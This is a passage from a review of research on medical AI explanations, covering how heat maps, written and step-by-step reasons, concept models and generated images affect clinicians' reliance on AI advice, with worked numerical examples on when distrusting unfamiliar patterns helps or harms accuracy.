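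Participants' decisions did not support this preference. Over all cases, none of the versions made a significant difference to accuracy. When the suggestion was wrong, participants given written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those given heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. Participants agreed with the system 67.3% of the time when it gave written reasons and 63.8% on average with the other explanations.

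Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was clinically correct. This is different from faithfulness. A text might correctly describe a shadow at the bottom of the lung and then blame pneumonia, when part of the lung has in fact collapsed. The description would be correct and the diagnosis wrong, and neither would reveal what the model had used. The researchers divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four combinations:

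| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **More correct explanation** | Convincing | Misleading |
| **Less correct explanation** | Confusing | Revealing |

Explanations helped in the "convincing" and "revealing" cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In those cases, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw only the advice. In the "misleading" and "confusing" cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Showing both formats lowered it by 3.9 points, though this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

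The "misleading" cases resemble the plausible explanations of wrong predictions that worried Jin and colleagues. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a mostly correct text explanation than when it came with no explanation.

The "confusing" cases in this experiment most closely resemble a sound but unfamiliar finding, because the advice was right but the reason given for it looked wrong to an expert. Participants were 6.6 points more accurate in these cases with text than with heat maps. Some apparently rejected good advice because the heat map was poor, but accepted it when the explanation was a poor piece of text. Text made people more likely to agree with the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The comparison with unfamiliar findings is only partial, because these explanations contained mistakes about the X-ray, while a faithful account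 of a new pattern might be correct and merely look mistaken.

Perhaps the two formats worked well together because doctors could check one against the other. If the text describes the right lung and the heat map highlights the left, something is wrong. But checking takes time, and participants spent 43.1 seconds on each X-ray with both formats, compared with 36.0 seconds with no explanation.

### Step-by-step reasons helped radiologists

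An experiment with specialists gives a more favourable picture of written explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats:

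- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short reason for each;
- a single diagnosis with the reasoning set out step by step.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list of five gave no significant benefit.

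When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model in 80.0% of cases with the list and about 30% with either of the other two formats. The step-by-step reasoning therefore did not cause the over-reliance that written explanations caused among Kayser's participants. Spitzer and colleagues think radiologists could follow the steps and find the mistake. They suggest the list did harm because five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking about others.

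Slightly better advice is a simpler explanation for part of the benefit to radiologists in the step-by-step group. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as adding explanation. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned this way and in 75% when it gave a diagnosis with little explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate these effects in two ways, with different results. In a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the step-by-step format still did better. But when they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with little explanation. The second comparison is fairer but leaves out many of the harder patients, for whom an explanation might matter most. The 7.2-point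 advantage was also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.081) when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

Even if the benefit is real, it need not come from faithful explanations. A radiologist can check each step against the scan as a claim about the patient, whether or not the steps describe how GPT-4 reached its answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) object to showing such steps at all. They argue that the steps resemble human thought, so users see the system as a mind with superior knowledge and defer to it. They recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons. They report no experiment of their own, and the radiologists' behaviour counts against the strongest form of their argument. Specialists who saw the steps were no more likely to repeat a wrong diagnosis than those who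 saw hardly any explanation. The behaviour of lay people in the skin experiment fit the argument better.

### Familiar reasons and melanoma

The system that gives dermatologists reasons from their own list of signs provides the best available test of whether familiar reasons improve decisions. An earlier study of the system by Chanda and colleagues found that the reasons raised trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) used an improved version to test whether the reasons also raised accuracy.

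In this study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and moles while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. They first saw the images with only the system's diagnosis, and later saw the same images with the reasons in words and the relevant areas marked. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a dermatologist got right, rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanations (p = 0.013).

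A gain of 2.8 percentage points is about one more correct diagnosis in every 36 images. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Some of the gain may come from practice, because everyone saw the images first without reasons and then with them. No group saw the images twice without reasons, so the effect of practice is unknown.

Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system and when the lesion was complex, which the researchers take as a sign of greater mental effort. So when the system gave an unexpected diagnosis, dermatologists seem to have looked again rather than simply dismissing it.

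The study compared familiar explanations with no explanations. It had no group that saw accurate but unfamiliar explanations, so the improvement might come from the familiarity of the signs, from having the relevant area marked, or from having any explanation a dermatologist could check.

### Acting on advice without a familiar reason

Several of these experiments show that clinicians will act on advice given without a reason. Primary care doctors improved greatly with a prediction alone. When GPT-4's diagnosis and brief comments were right, radiologists who saw almost no explanation gave the same diagnosis in 90.1% of cases, and those who saw correct step-by-step reasons did so in 90.8%. Some would have reached that diagnosis without the advice, but adding the step-by-step reasons made little difference.

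The EAGLE trial tested ECG screening for a weak heart. Doctors cannot see the signal in the tracing, so a clinician who responds to an alert can rely only on how often such alerts have been right. The usual response is an ultrasound scan, which is easy to justify because it is safe and soon shows whether the heart is weak. Clinicians have no such check for a vasopressor dose recommended for an unfamiliar reason.

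Doctors may follow unexplained advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 241 people online who said they were practising doctors and asked them to imagine treating an invented disease with a drug still under development. The results cover the 223 who answered the control questions correctly. In each of two experiments, participants saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive, without an explanation. For each patient, participants chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

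In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. Yet participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates.

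Following the labels made them look right. With those treatment rates, the expected numbers of recoveries among 30 patients in each group are:

labelled highly sensitive: 30 × (0.893 × 0.70 + 0.107 × 0.20) ≈ 19

labelled less sensitive: 30 × (0.557 × 0.70 + 0.443 × 0.20) ≈ 14

A doctor who noticed only how many patients recovered would conclude that the system was right, but the second group had done worse because fewer of them received the drug. As with the asthma rule for pneumonia, treatment decisions had produced the pattern that seemed to justify them. The error was also hard to discover, because a participant who treated 89% of the highly sensitive group left only about three untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug.

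In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Participants still gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive group and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the others, when the correct rating was 0.

These doctors had no other information to rely on, since the disease was invented, the patients had no history, and nobody had told participants whether the system had been tested. Trusting the labels at first was therefore reasonable, and the mistake was not revising that trust. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human colleague, so they cannot show that AI caused the errors. In an earlier study by the same research team, lay people made the same errors with labels that did not mention AI.

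Doctors who have a familiar alternative can be much harder to persuade. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) studied how 372 Danish primary care doctors diagnosed bacterial urinary tract infections. Laboratory confirmation takes days, so doctors usually rely on symptoms and a urine dipstick, a quick but imperfect test. The doctors read about each patient, estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then received a further result, randomly chosen to come from either a dipstick or an AI tool that used the patient's data, and could change their minds. The researchers told them that both were equally accurate.

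Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI tool, and about a third of them largely ignored it. The doctors who ignored it worked in clinics that used less technology overall, but linked records showed no clear difference in how they practised or prescribed, so there is no sign that only weaker doctors reject such advice. They tended to be sceptical of the tool and to complain that they could not see how it worked, while doctors who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or that it drew on more data than they had.

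This is good evidence that familiarity affects decisions when accuracy is equal, but it concerns a familiar source of information, not a familiar reason. Doctors might also have given the AI prediction less weight than the dipstick result because they suspected it repeated patient data they had already considered. In another part of the experiment, the researchers showed some doctors both a dipstick result and an AI prediction, and told them that the prediction already took the result into account. These doctors still changed their estimates almost as much as if the two had been independent. Since they counted the same evidence twice, concern about overlap is probably not why doctors gave the AI tool less weight.

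The doctors also misread the tool when they did use it. On published figures, the part of the dipstick test that the researchers varied is positive in 81% of people with an infection and negative in 58% of people without one. For a patient who starts with a 50% chance of infection:

after a positive result: 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.42) = 66%

after a negative result: 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.58) = 25%

A negative result should therefore change a doctor's mind more than a positive one. With the dipstick, doctors behaved as if they knew this. With the AI tool, they treated positive and negative results as equally informative, giving about the right weight to positive results and too little to negative ones. So they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, although the two negative results were equally strong evidence that the patient did not need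 antibiotics.

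## When judging advice by its plausibility helps and when it does harm

Rejecting advice because the reason for it looks odd isn't always a mistake, though Han and colleagues called it a cognitive bias when experts marked down models whose explanations looked wrong. Whether it is a mistake depends on how often odd explanations come with wrong advice and on how well the doctor would do without the advice.

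### The case for distrusting an odd explanation

A doctor usually can't check on the spot whether advice is right, but can check whether the reason for it makes sense. Suppose an AI system is right for 80 patients out of 100. Its explanations look odd for 8 of those 80 (10%) and for 8 of the other 20 (40%). The advice is therefore right for half of the 16 patients with odd explanations, and for 72 of the 84 with plausible ones (86%). A doctor who would be right 70% of the time without the AI in both groups would do better to follow the advice when the explanation is plausible and reject it when the explanation is odd.

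Rejecting advice with an odd explanation helps only because odd explanations are more common when the advice is wrong. If 40% of explanations looked odd for right and wrong advice alike, advice with an odd explanation would be right 80% of the time, the same as the rest, and the doctor would lose accuracy by rejecting any of it. A model that uses many sound but unfamiliar patterns comes closer to this case, because the explanations for its right answers often look odd too.

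Chen, Feng and colleagues identify two kinds of knowledge that can expose a mistake. One is relevance, or knowing which information should matter. A doctor who knows where the prostate is can dismiss a heat map that highlights something else. The other is mechanism, or knowing how the information should affect the answer. Doctors knew asthma was relevant to pneumonia but objected when a model treated it as a sign of low risk.

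Doctors seem to use plausibility in this way. In the study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, the surgeons rated the heat maps' plausibility at 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final diagnosis agreed with the model's, and 3.82 when it didn't. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is only a rough sign of acceptance, since a surgeon who ignored the model could still reach the same diagnosis. The surgeons also made their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, so some may have rated a map as implausible because they already disagreed with the model's diagnosis.

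There is less evidence that plausibility is a good guide to whether a model is right. In *VisFIS* (2022), models that answer questions about images were more often right when their explanations were more plausible, as long as the explanations were highly faithful. With unfaithful explanations, the relation was weaker or absent.

The medical results are mixed. In one test of 16 heat-map methods on brain tumours, Jin's group found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between a map's plausibility and the probability the model gave to the right answer. But the group's other study found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions. A neurosurgeon who judged advice by its heat map would therefore have had, at best, a weak sign of whether the advice was right.

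### What an explanation cannot reveal on its own

Using an explanation to spot a mistake takes some knowledge of the subject. Chen, Feng and colleagues express this as two theorems, which need a few symbols:

- X is the information about a patient, and Y is the right answer for that patient.
- g is the model, and Ŷ is its prediction.
- Z is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- E is an explanation calculated from the model.
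- H is what the person already knows about the task, which may be partly wrong.

The first theorem covers cases where the person sees the explanation E but not the prediction Ŷ. E can then help the person guess Ŷ, because both come from the same model. The second theorem covers the usual situation in a clinic, where the person sees both. In that case, E cannot help the person judge Y or Z any better than Ŷ alone does, unless the person has relevant knowledge H.

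The proof rests on where the explanation comes from. Anyone who had the model and the patient's data could calculate E without knowing the right answer. Once X and g are fixed, E therefore adds no information about whether the model is wrong:

P(Z | X, g, E) = P(Z | X, g)

Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. A model classes one article as sport, and an explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this string of letters with sport, but can't tell whether the connection is sensible. A human reader can, because they know what basketball is.

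It follows that someone without relevant knowledge cannot use such an explanation to do better than the model, so their best option is to follow every prediction. In the researchers' experiment on predicting incomes, people agreed with the model more when letters replaced the feature names. This fits the conclusion, though the researchers point out that the experiment does not directly test the theorems.

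The theorems concern one case at a time and assume that people use all the information they have rationally. They also assume that the explanation comes from the model alone and that Ŷ is the best prediction the model can make, so nothing inside the model could improve it.

For example, a confidence score of 55% comes from the model and seems to signal a likely error. But a doctor can rely on that signal only if someone has compared the model's predictions with patients' true diagnoses and found that those made with 55% confidence are right about 55% of the time. That comparison adds information from outside the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest including this kind of information in explanations, such as how often the model has been right when it relied on a particular feature.

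A doctor may have no knowledge relevant to an unfamiliar pattern. In that case, accepting the advice because its explanation is faithful is no more justified than rejecting it because the explanation is strange.

### Tasks where people know the answer, and tasks where they don't

How much relevant knowledge a person has depends on the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish emulation tasks, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that people already know, from discovery tasks, in which people don't fully know the answers. Recognising objects in photographs is an emulation task, while predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime is a discovery task. Many tasks fall between these two types.

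In a pure emulation task, a person who sees the prediction already knows whether it is right, so an explanation can't improve their decision. It may still help a developer find out why the model made a mistake. In a discovery task, the person needs help but has less knowledge for judging the explanation.

Doctors judge the plausibility of advice most reliably when they hardly need the advice, as with an obvious fracture. Their judgement is least reliable in tasks like detecting a weak heart from an ECG, where the model uses a signal that doctors can't see. Unfamiliar patterns are most valuable in these tasks, so rejecting them there does the most harm.

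Even in a discovery task, doctors may know that some things cannot matter. A radiologist who can't tell whether an X-ray shows COVID-19 still knows that the letter marking the patient's left side is not a symptom. Doctors are therefore much better justified in rejecting a model because it relies on that letter than because it relies on a blood test with no known connection to the illness, since they don't know whether the blood test matters.

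Explanations can also add to what people know. Chen, Feng and colleagues represent this as a change in H over time, in which an explanation seen today affects the knowledge a person brings to the next case. If researchers confirm that the length of DNA fragments in the blood is a sign of Alzheimer's disease, an explanation that cites fragment length will stop looking odd.

People can learn something false in the same way. The word "Chicago" may have been a sign of a fake hotel review because invented stays lack local detail, which could be true of fake reviews for any city. But Chen, Feng and colleagues give a second reason, which is that the fakes in this dataset came from paid writers asked to describe hotels in Chicago. Someone who learned that "Chicago" means "fake" might have learned an artefact of the dataset. An explanation can suggest new knowledge, but that knowledge still has to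 be tested on other data.

### When a doctor and an AI system can beat either alone

Jin and colleagues ask how accurate a doctor and an AI system can be together. Let h be the doctor's accuracy alone, m the AI's alone, and t their accuracy as a pair. The doctor either accepts the AI's answer or rejects it and uses their own.

Their first theorem concerns a doctor who is just as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice. If the doctor accepts a share a of all advice, then

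t = a × m + (1 − a) × h

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it cannot exceed the larger one. If the AI is right 80% of the time, and the doctor is right 70% of the time and accepts 90% of the advice, the pair is right 79% of the time, which is better than the doctor alone but slightly worse than the AI alone.

The same limit applies when plausible explanations make the doctor accept more advice but are equally common for right and wrong advice. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an AI is right 90% of the time, and a more plausible explanation method raises acceptance by 5 percentage points. One in ten of the extra acceptances is a mistake, so doctors accept wrong advice in another 0.5% of cases. They also accept right advice in another 4.5%, which the example leaves out. Accuracy may therefore rise if the doctor is less accurate than the AI, but it can't rise above 90%.

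The second theorem gives the conditions for beating both. Let r be the share of right advice that the doctor accepts and w the share of wrong advice that the doctor accepts. The pair's accuracy is then

t = m × r + h × [1 − m × r − (1 − m) × w]

The first part counts the right advice that the doctor accepted. The square brackets contain the share of all advice that the doctor rejected, and the doctor's own answer is right in a fraction h of those cases. To state the conditions, it helps to define

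c = h × (1 − m) ÷ [m × (1 − h)]

If the doctor is at least as accurate as the AI, the pair is more accurate than either alone when r > c × w. If the AI is more accurate, the pair is more accurate than either alone when r > c × w + (1 − c). Both conditions require the doctor to accept right advice more often than wrong advice.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor 70%, c is about 0.58. A doctor who accepts half of the wrong advice must then accept more than 71% of the right advice, and one who accepts 90% of the wrong advice must accept more than 94% of the right advice. The necessary difference between the two acceptance rates shrinks as the doctor and the AI get closer in accuracy, which Jin and colleagues also found in simulations.

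This result supports doctors who use plausibility to judge advice, provided that correct advice tends to come with more plausible explanations than incorrect advice. It also supports Jin and colleagues' objection to selecting explanation methods for their plausibility.

Experiments suggest that explanations seldom help people tell good advice from bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, observes that explanations had improved people's decisions in earlier studies only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two working together. We would expect this if explanations mainly made people accept more advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that, in most papers, explanations were no better than showing the AI's accuracy or confidence at helping the pair outperform both the person and the AI alone.

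Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems simplify how doctors use advice. A real doctor may combine the AI's answer with their own or keep both diagnoses open. The theorems also treat every error as equally serious, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

The proofs also assume that the doctor is equally accurate in every case, and the first theorem fails without this assumption. For example, an AI might be right for 80 patients in each of two groups of 100, while the doctor alone is right for 95 in the first group and 55 in the second. If the doctor rejects all the advice in the first group and accepts all of it in the second, the pair is right for 95 + 80 = 175 patients, compared with 160 for the AI alone and 150 for the doctor alone. The doctor accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, and does better only by knowing where their own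 judgement is strong.

### An example with 1,000 patients

An invented example shows how much a doctor might lose by rejecting unfamiliar advice. For 800 of 1,000 patients, the AI's explanation cites familiar signs, and the AI is right for 90% of them and the doctor alone for 85%. For the other 200, the explanation cites an unfamiliar pattern. The doctor alone is right for 50% of these patients, while the AI is right for 80% if the pattern is real and 40% if it is an artefact.

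A cautious doctor accepts 95% of the familiar advice but only 30% of the unfamiliar advice. A trusting doctor accepts 95% of both. Within each group, neither can tell right advice from wrong. For the 200 unfamiliar patients, if the pattern is real, the cautious doctor can expect to be right for

200 × (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 118

The table shows the expected number of right decisions.

| | Familiar (800) | Unfamiliar, real pattern (200) | Total if real | Unfamiliar, artefact (200) | Total if artefact |
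|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 680 | 100 | 780 | 100 | 780 |
| AI alone | 720 | 160 | 880 | 80 | 800 |
| Cautious doctor with AI | 718 | 118 | 836 | 94 | 812 |
| Trusting doctor with AI | 718 | 157 | 875 | 81 | 799 |

Caution leads to 39 fewer right decisions if the pattern is real and 13 more if it is an artefact. In the second case, the cautious doctor does better than both the AI and the doctor working alone. The doctor behaves the same way and sees the same kind of explanation in both cases, so we cannot tell from the behaviour or the explanation whether the caution was wise.

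The gain or loss comes from a simple formula:

change in right decisions = patients × reduction in acceptance × (doctor's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

The cautious doctor's acceptance of unfamiliar advice is 65 percentage points lower than the trusting doctor's, which gives

real pattern: 200 × 0.65 × (0.50 − 0.80) = −39

artefact: 200 × 0.65 × (0.50 − 0.40) = +13

Caution therefore helps when the AI is less accurate than the doctor in the cases where the doctor is cautious. The AI's overall accuracy doesn't show whether this is true. Even with the artefact, the AI gets 800 patients right and the doctor alone gets 780, so a doctor who knew only those totals might follow the AI for every patient and do worse than by being cautious in those cases.

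In practice, the doctor may not know whether the pattern is real. If p is the probability that it is an artefact, the AI's expected accuracy for the 200 patients is 0.80 × (1 − p) + 0.40 × p. This falls below the doctor's 50% only when p is more than 75%, so rejecting the advice is the better choice only if the strange explanation makes the doctor fairly sure that the pattern is an artefact. The threshold is this high because the doctor is right for only half of these patients. If the doctor were right for 70% of them, rejecting the advice would be better once p passed 25%.

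The example also shows that accepting right advice more often than wrong advice isn't enough to beat the AI. When the pattern is real, the cautious doctor accepts 83% of the right advice and 73% of the wrong advice, but still gets 44 fewer patients right than the AI alone. Jin and colleagues' formula gives the pair a total of about 872 instead of 836, because it assumes that the doctor is right 78% of the time when rejecting advice. Here, most of the rejected advice is about patients the doctor gets right only half the time.

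Some of the loss might disappear if the system gave no reason. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse an economic model in which a doctor and an AI can disagree because one noticed something the other missed, or because they interpret the same thing differently. When doctors can't see the AI's reasons, they may attribute part of the disagreement to having missed something. An AI they can't interpret can therefore persuade them more, especially if they are poor at detecting abnormalities. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a strange explanation could lead doctors to reject advice they would have accepted without one. Rejecting the advice would help if it were based on an artefact and do harm if the pattern were real.

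### Agreement can be misleading too

A plausible explanation carries the risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence that supports what one already believes. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, sees the AI predict it and finds the suspicious shadow highlighted may stop looking for other causes. If the shadow actually comes from a collapsed part of the lung, both the doctor's diagnosis and the AI's prediction are wrong.

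When a doctor and an AI agree on a diagnosis, how much that should reassure the doctor depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each chooses between the same two diagnoses for 1,000 patients, and the doctor is wrong for 150 and the AI for 100. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong for about 15 patients and both right for about 765, so a diagnosis they agree on is right 98% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they might both be wrong for 80 patients and both right for 830, even though each is as accurate as before. An agreed diagnosis is then right only 91% of the time, and 80 wrong diagnoses look confirmed instead of 15.

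A model trained on doctors' diagnoses is likely to share their mistakes, because it can learn to overlook or misread the same things. When the model and a doctor agree, a familiar explanation doesn't make their agreement stronger evidence if it cites the same sign that misled the doctor. Familiar explanations can also reassure developers, who may take a good match between the model's explanations and doctors' reasons as evidence that the system works.

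People may also fail to notice when an explanation reveals a problem. *Sensible AI* (2022) applies the work of Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who argued that people making sense of a situation usually settle for a plausible account instead of looking for an accurate one. It cites studies in which people used explanations to confirm that a model was working, even though the explanations exposed faults in it. It gives the example of a radiologist whose model relies on a spurious correlation. The model's heat map could show this, but the radiologist may not study it closely enough to notice.

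Doctors tend to check advice more carefully when they disagree with it, as the dermatologists' eye movements suggested. This protects them somewhat from wrong advice when its explanation seems odd, but does little when the explanation seems plausible. A sound but unfamiliar finding may also get much closer scrutiny than a familiar mistake.

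## Choosing how to present an unfamiliar pattern

Developers whose model relies on an unfamiliar pattern can change the model, teach clinicians the pattern, or change what appears on the screen next to the advice. No published experiment seems to have compared these approaches using the same confirmed pattern, so developers must choose partly on the basis of argument and evidence from other tasks. Whether the pattern has passed the checks on new patients matters most, because a persuasive presentation does harm if the pattern is an artefact.

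### Making the model use expected patterns

Developers can avoid surprising clinicians by building a model that relies on patterns they recognise. The easiest method is to fix the direction of an effect in advance. A developer might require that the predicted risk of death never falls as lactate rises, if nothing else changes. Software for building decision-tree models can enforce this rule during training by rejecting any split of the data that breaks it. The rule removes some odd relations that arise by chance, but it does harm if clinicians chose the direction wrongly. In sepsis, for example, very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, so a model whose predicted risk could only rise with temperature would underestimate the danger to cold patients.

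An additive model lets people inspect each effect after training and change it. It adds up separate contributions:

log odds of death = baseline + effect of age + effect of asthma + effect of blood pressure + …

In their 2015 paper on pneumonia, Rich Caruana and colleagues used a model that shows each effect in its own graph. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could therefore redraw or delete the asthma graph.

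However, editing the graph does not by itself correct the predicted risk. In the invented pneumonia example, 5% of patients with asthma died, compared with 10% of the others, so the asthma effect is about −0.75 in log-odds. Deleting it raises the predicted risk for patients with asthma to 10%, but their risk without intensive care was 20%. To predict that, the model would need an asthma effect of about +0.81. No one can estimate that number from the hospital's records, so it has to come from other medical evidence. Constraining the model so that asthma cannot lower the predicted risk would leave the same gap. If the model also uses inhalers, the doctor would have to edit the inhaler graph too.

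A third method has the model predict through named clinical concepts. The model first estimates whether each concept is present, such as "plaque" or "scale" in a photograph of skin, and then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates. The melanoma system that gave dermatologists reasons from their own list works similarly. In some concept models, users can also correct an estimate and see whether the diagnosis changes.

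*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 clinicians who had expertise in dermatology. Each judged ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model estimated 22 concepts and gave the right diagnosis for seven of the ten. Clinicians could move a slider for each concept, and seven clinicians made 93 changes in total.

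Clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 65.6% of cases where they had moved a slider and 81.8% where they hadn't (p = 0.03). Furby and colleagues think corrections helped clinicians match their trust to the model's 70% accuracy. But clinicians chose when to move the sliders, and probably did so when they already doubted the diagnosis. Clinicians' accuracy was almost the same with corrections (78.6%) as without (78.0%).

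All 12 clinicians saw the concepts, so the evidence that seeing concepts helps comes from a second study, in which 104 lay people played blackjack. The concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. With a model that was right about 99% of the time, players were 84.6% accurate when they saw only its suggested moves and 91.0% when they also saw the concepts. With a less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, the benefit of concepts was just significant (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test). Players who corrected concepts agreed with the model more often but were not significantly more accurate.

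The clinicians' corrections often made the concept estimates more accurate without improving the model's final answer. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than people would. A model can therefore use familiar concepts but combine them in an unfamiliar way.

Concept models also take a lot of work to build, because experts have to label the concepts in thousands of images. Rare signs tend to be left out. For example, the skin dataset had 48 concepts, but the researchers kept only the 22 that occurred at least 50 times. The list of concepts also can't include a useful pattern that nobody has named.

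### Training a model to give expected explanations

Developers can also reward a model during training for giving the explanation that experts expect. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × mismatch between the explanation and the area an expert marked

where λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The hope is that a model whose explanations point to the right area will also use the right area.

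Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with artificial images instead of medical ones. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the item. They also added a shortcut, either a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background or a tint over the whole image. In the most extreme versions, the shortcut matched the correct answer in 95% of the training images. In the main test the shortcut was random, so a network that relied on it would do badly.

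They compared two kinds of training. One rewarded heat maps that concentrated on the clothing. The other changed the training images, for example by including copies that showed only the clothing.

| Kind of training | Largest average gain in plausibility or accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewarding expected heat maps | Plausibility up 14 points, accuracy up 1.6 points |
| Changing the training images | Accuracy up 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility |

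Plausibility means the share of the heat map's importance that fell on the clothing. The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose λ by its results on the same test images. They did this for both kinds of training, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

Removing the clothing's surroundings worked best when the shortcut was a square or a background, since both lie outside the clothing. It helped less with a tint, which also covers the clothing. With the strongest background shortcut, training on the clothing alone made the network more accurate and less dependent on the background, but all six explanation methods scored worse on faithfulness.

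These results are a strong argument against rewarding expected explanations when a model may have found something new. If the useful signal lies outside the area that experts marked, the reward may make the model stop using it. Or the model may keep using the signal while the heat map shifts to the expected area. In that case, clinicians would see a plausible explanation that hid the finding, so nobody would know to check it.

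*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) proposes checking the model itself. For a given patient, the method finds a smallest set of features that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. It then tests whether the model depends on "critical symptoms", which doctors consider enough for a diagnosis on their own. The model fails the test for that patient if the other features could produce the same diagnosis without the critical symptom.

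This answer is exact for the model, unlike a feature importance score. But a model also fails if it has found another valid way to reach the right diagnosis, so the test doesn't distinguish a useful discovery from a mistake. It suits cases where doctors are sure that one symptom should be decisive.

Using only expected patterns makes sense when checks have shown that the unfamiliar one is an artefact or unsafe to act on, or when familiar signs work nearly as well. It is a poor choice when the unfamiliar pattern has been confirmed and improves predictions. In the invented example with 1,000 patients, the real pattern let the AI decide correctly for 160 of 200 patients, compared with 100 for the doctor alone. A model limited to signs the doctor already uses might lose most of that advantage.

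### Making the pattern visible

Poplin and colleagues' heat maps showed where in the retina a network found signs of a patient's sex, but not what differed there between men and women. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, try to answer that by generating images that exaggerate one feature at a time. Their method has four steps:

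1. Train a classifier, and continue only if it performs well on images it has not seen (an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more).
2. Train an image generator on the same images, and penalise it when the classifier responds differently to a copy than to the original. The generator then has to reproduce the details that matter to the classifier, even if they are subtle.
3. Turn each of the generator's internal controls up and down, and keep those that most often change the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15.
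4. Show the altered images to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists, who describe what changed and suggest why it might help the prediction.

They applied the method to eight tasks using photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Some of the features it found were already well known, such as an enlarged heart on an abnormal chest X-ray, which suggests that the method can identify real signs.

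Other features were probably artefacts. Thicker eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It also made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. A clinician looking at a heat map that highlighted the edge of the eyelid could easily have mistaken the highlighted area for a medical sign.

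For sex, the generated images showed that the network associated men with more visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The images made the pattern clear but did not explain it. The panel thought the men and women in this dataset might differ in short-sightedness or pigmentation.

One feature was misleading, and explaining why required knowledge of the clinic. A pale ring around the cornea, which is more common in older people, made the classifier less likely to predict poorly controlled diabetes. The panel had expected the reverse, because the blood measure of diabetes control tends to rise with age. The photographs came from an eye screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suspected the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

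Paler eyelid edges made the classifier more likely to predict poorly controlled diabetes. Changes in the glands there may be the reason, but confirming that would need further research.

The method needs a lot of data and computing power, and works best on standardised images. Experts could see some of the changes but not describe or explain them. Large changes can also make an image unrealistic. *TACE* (2024), which proposes a rival method for images of tumours, reports that the generator Lang and colleagues used often alters the organ's shape. Clinicians might then learn to look for differences that do not occur in patients.

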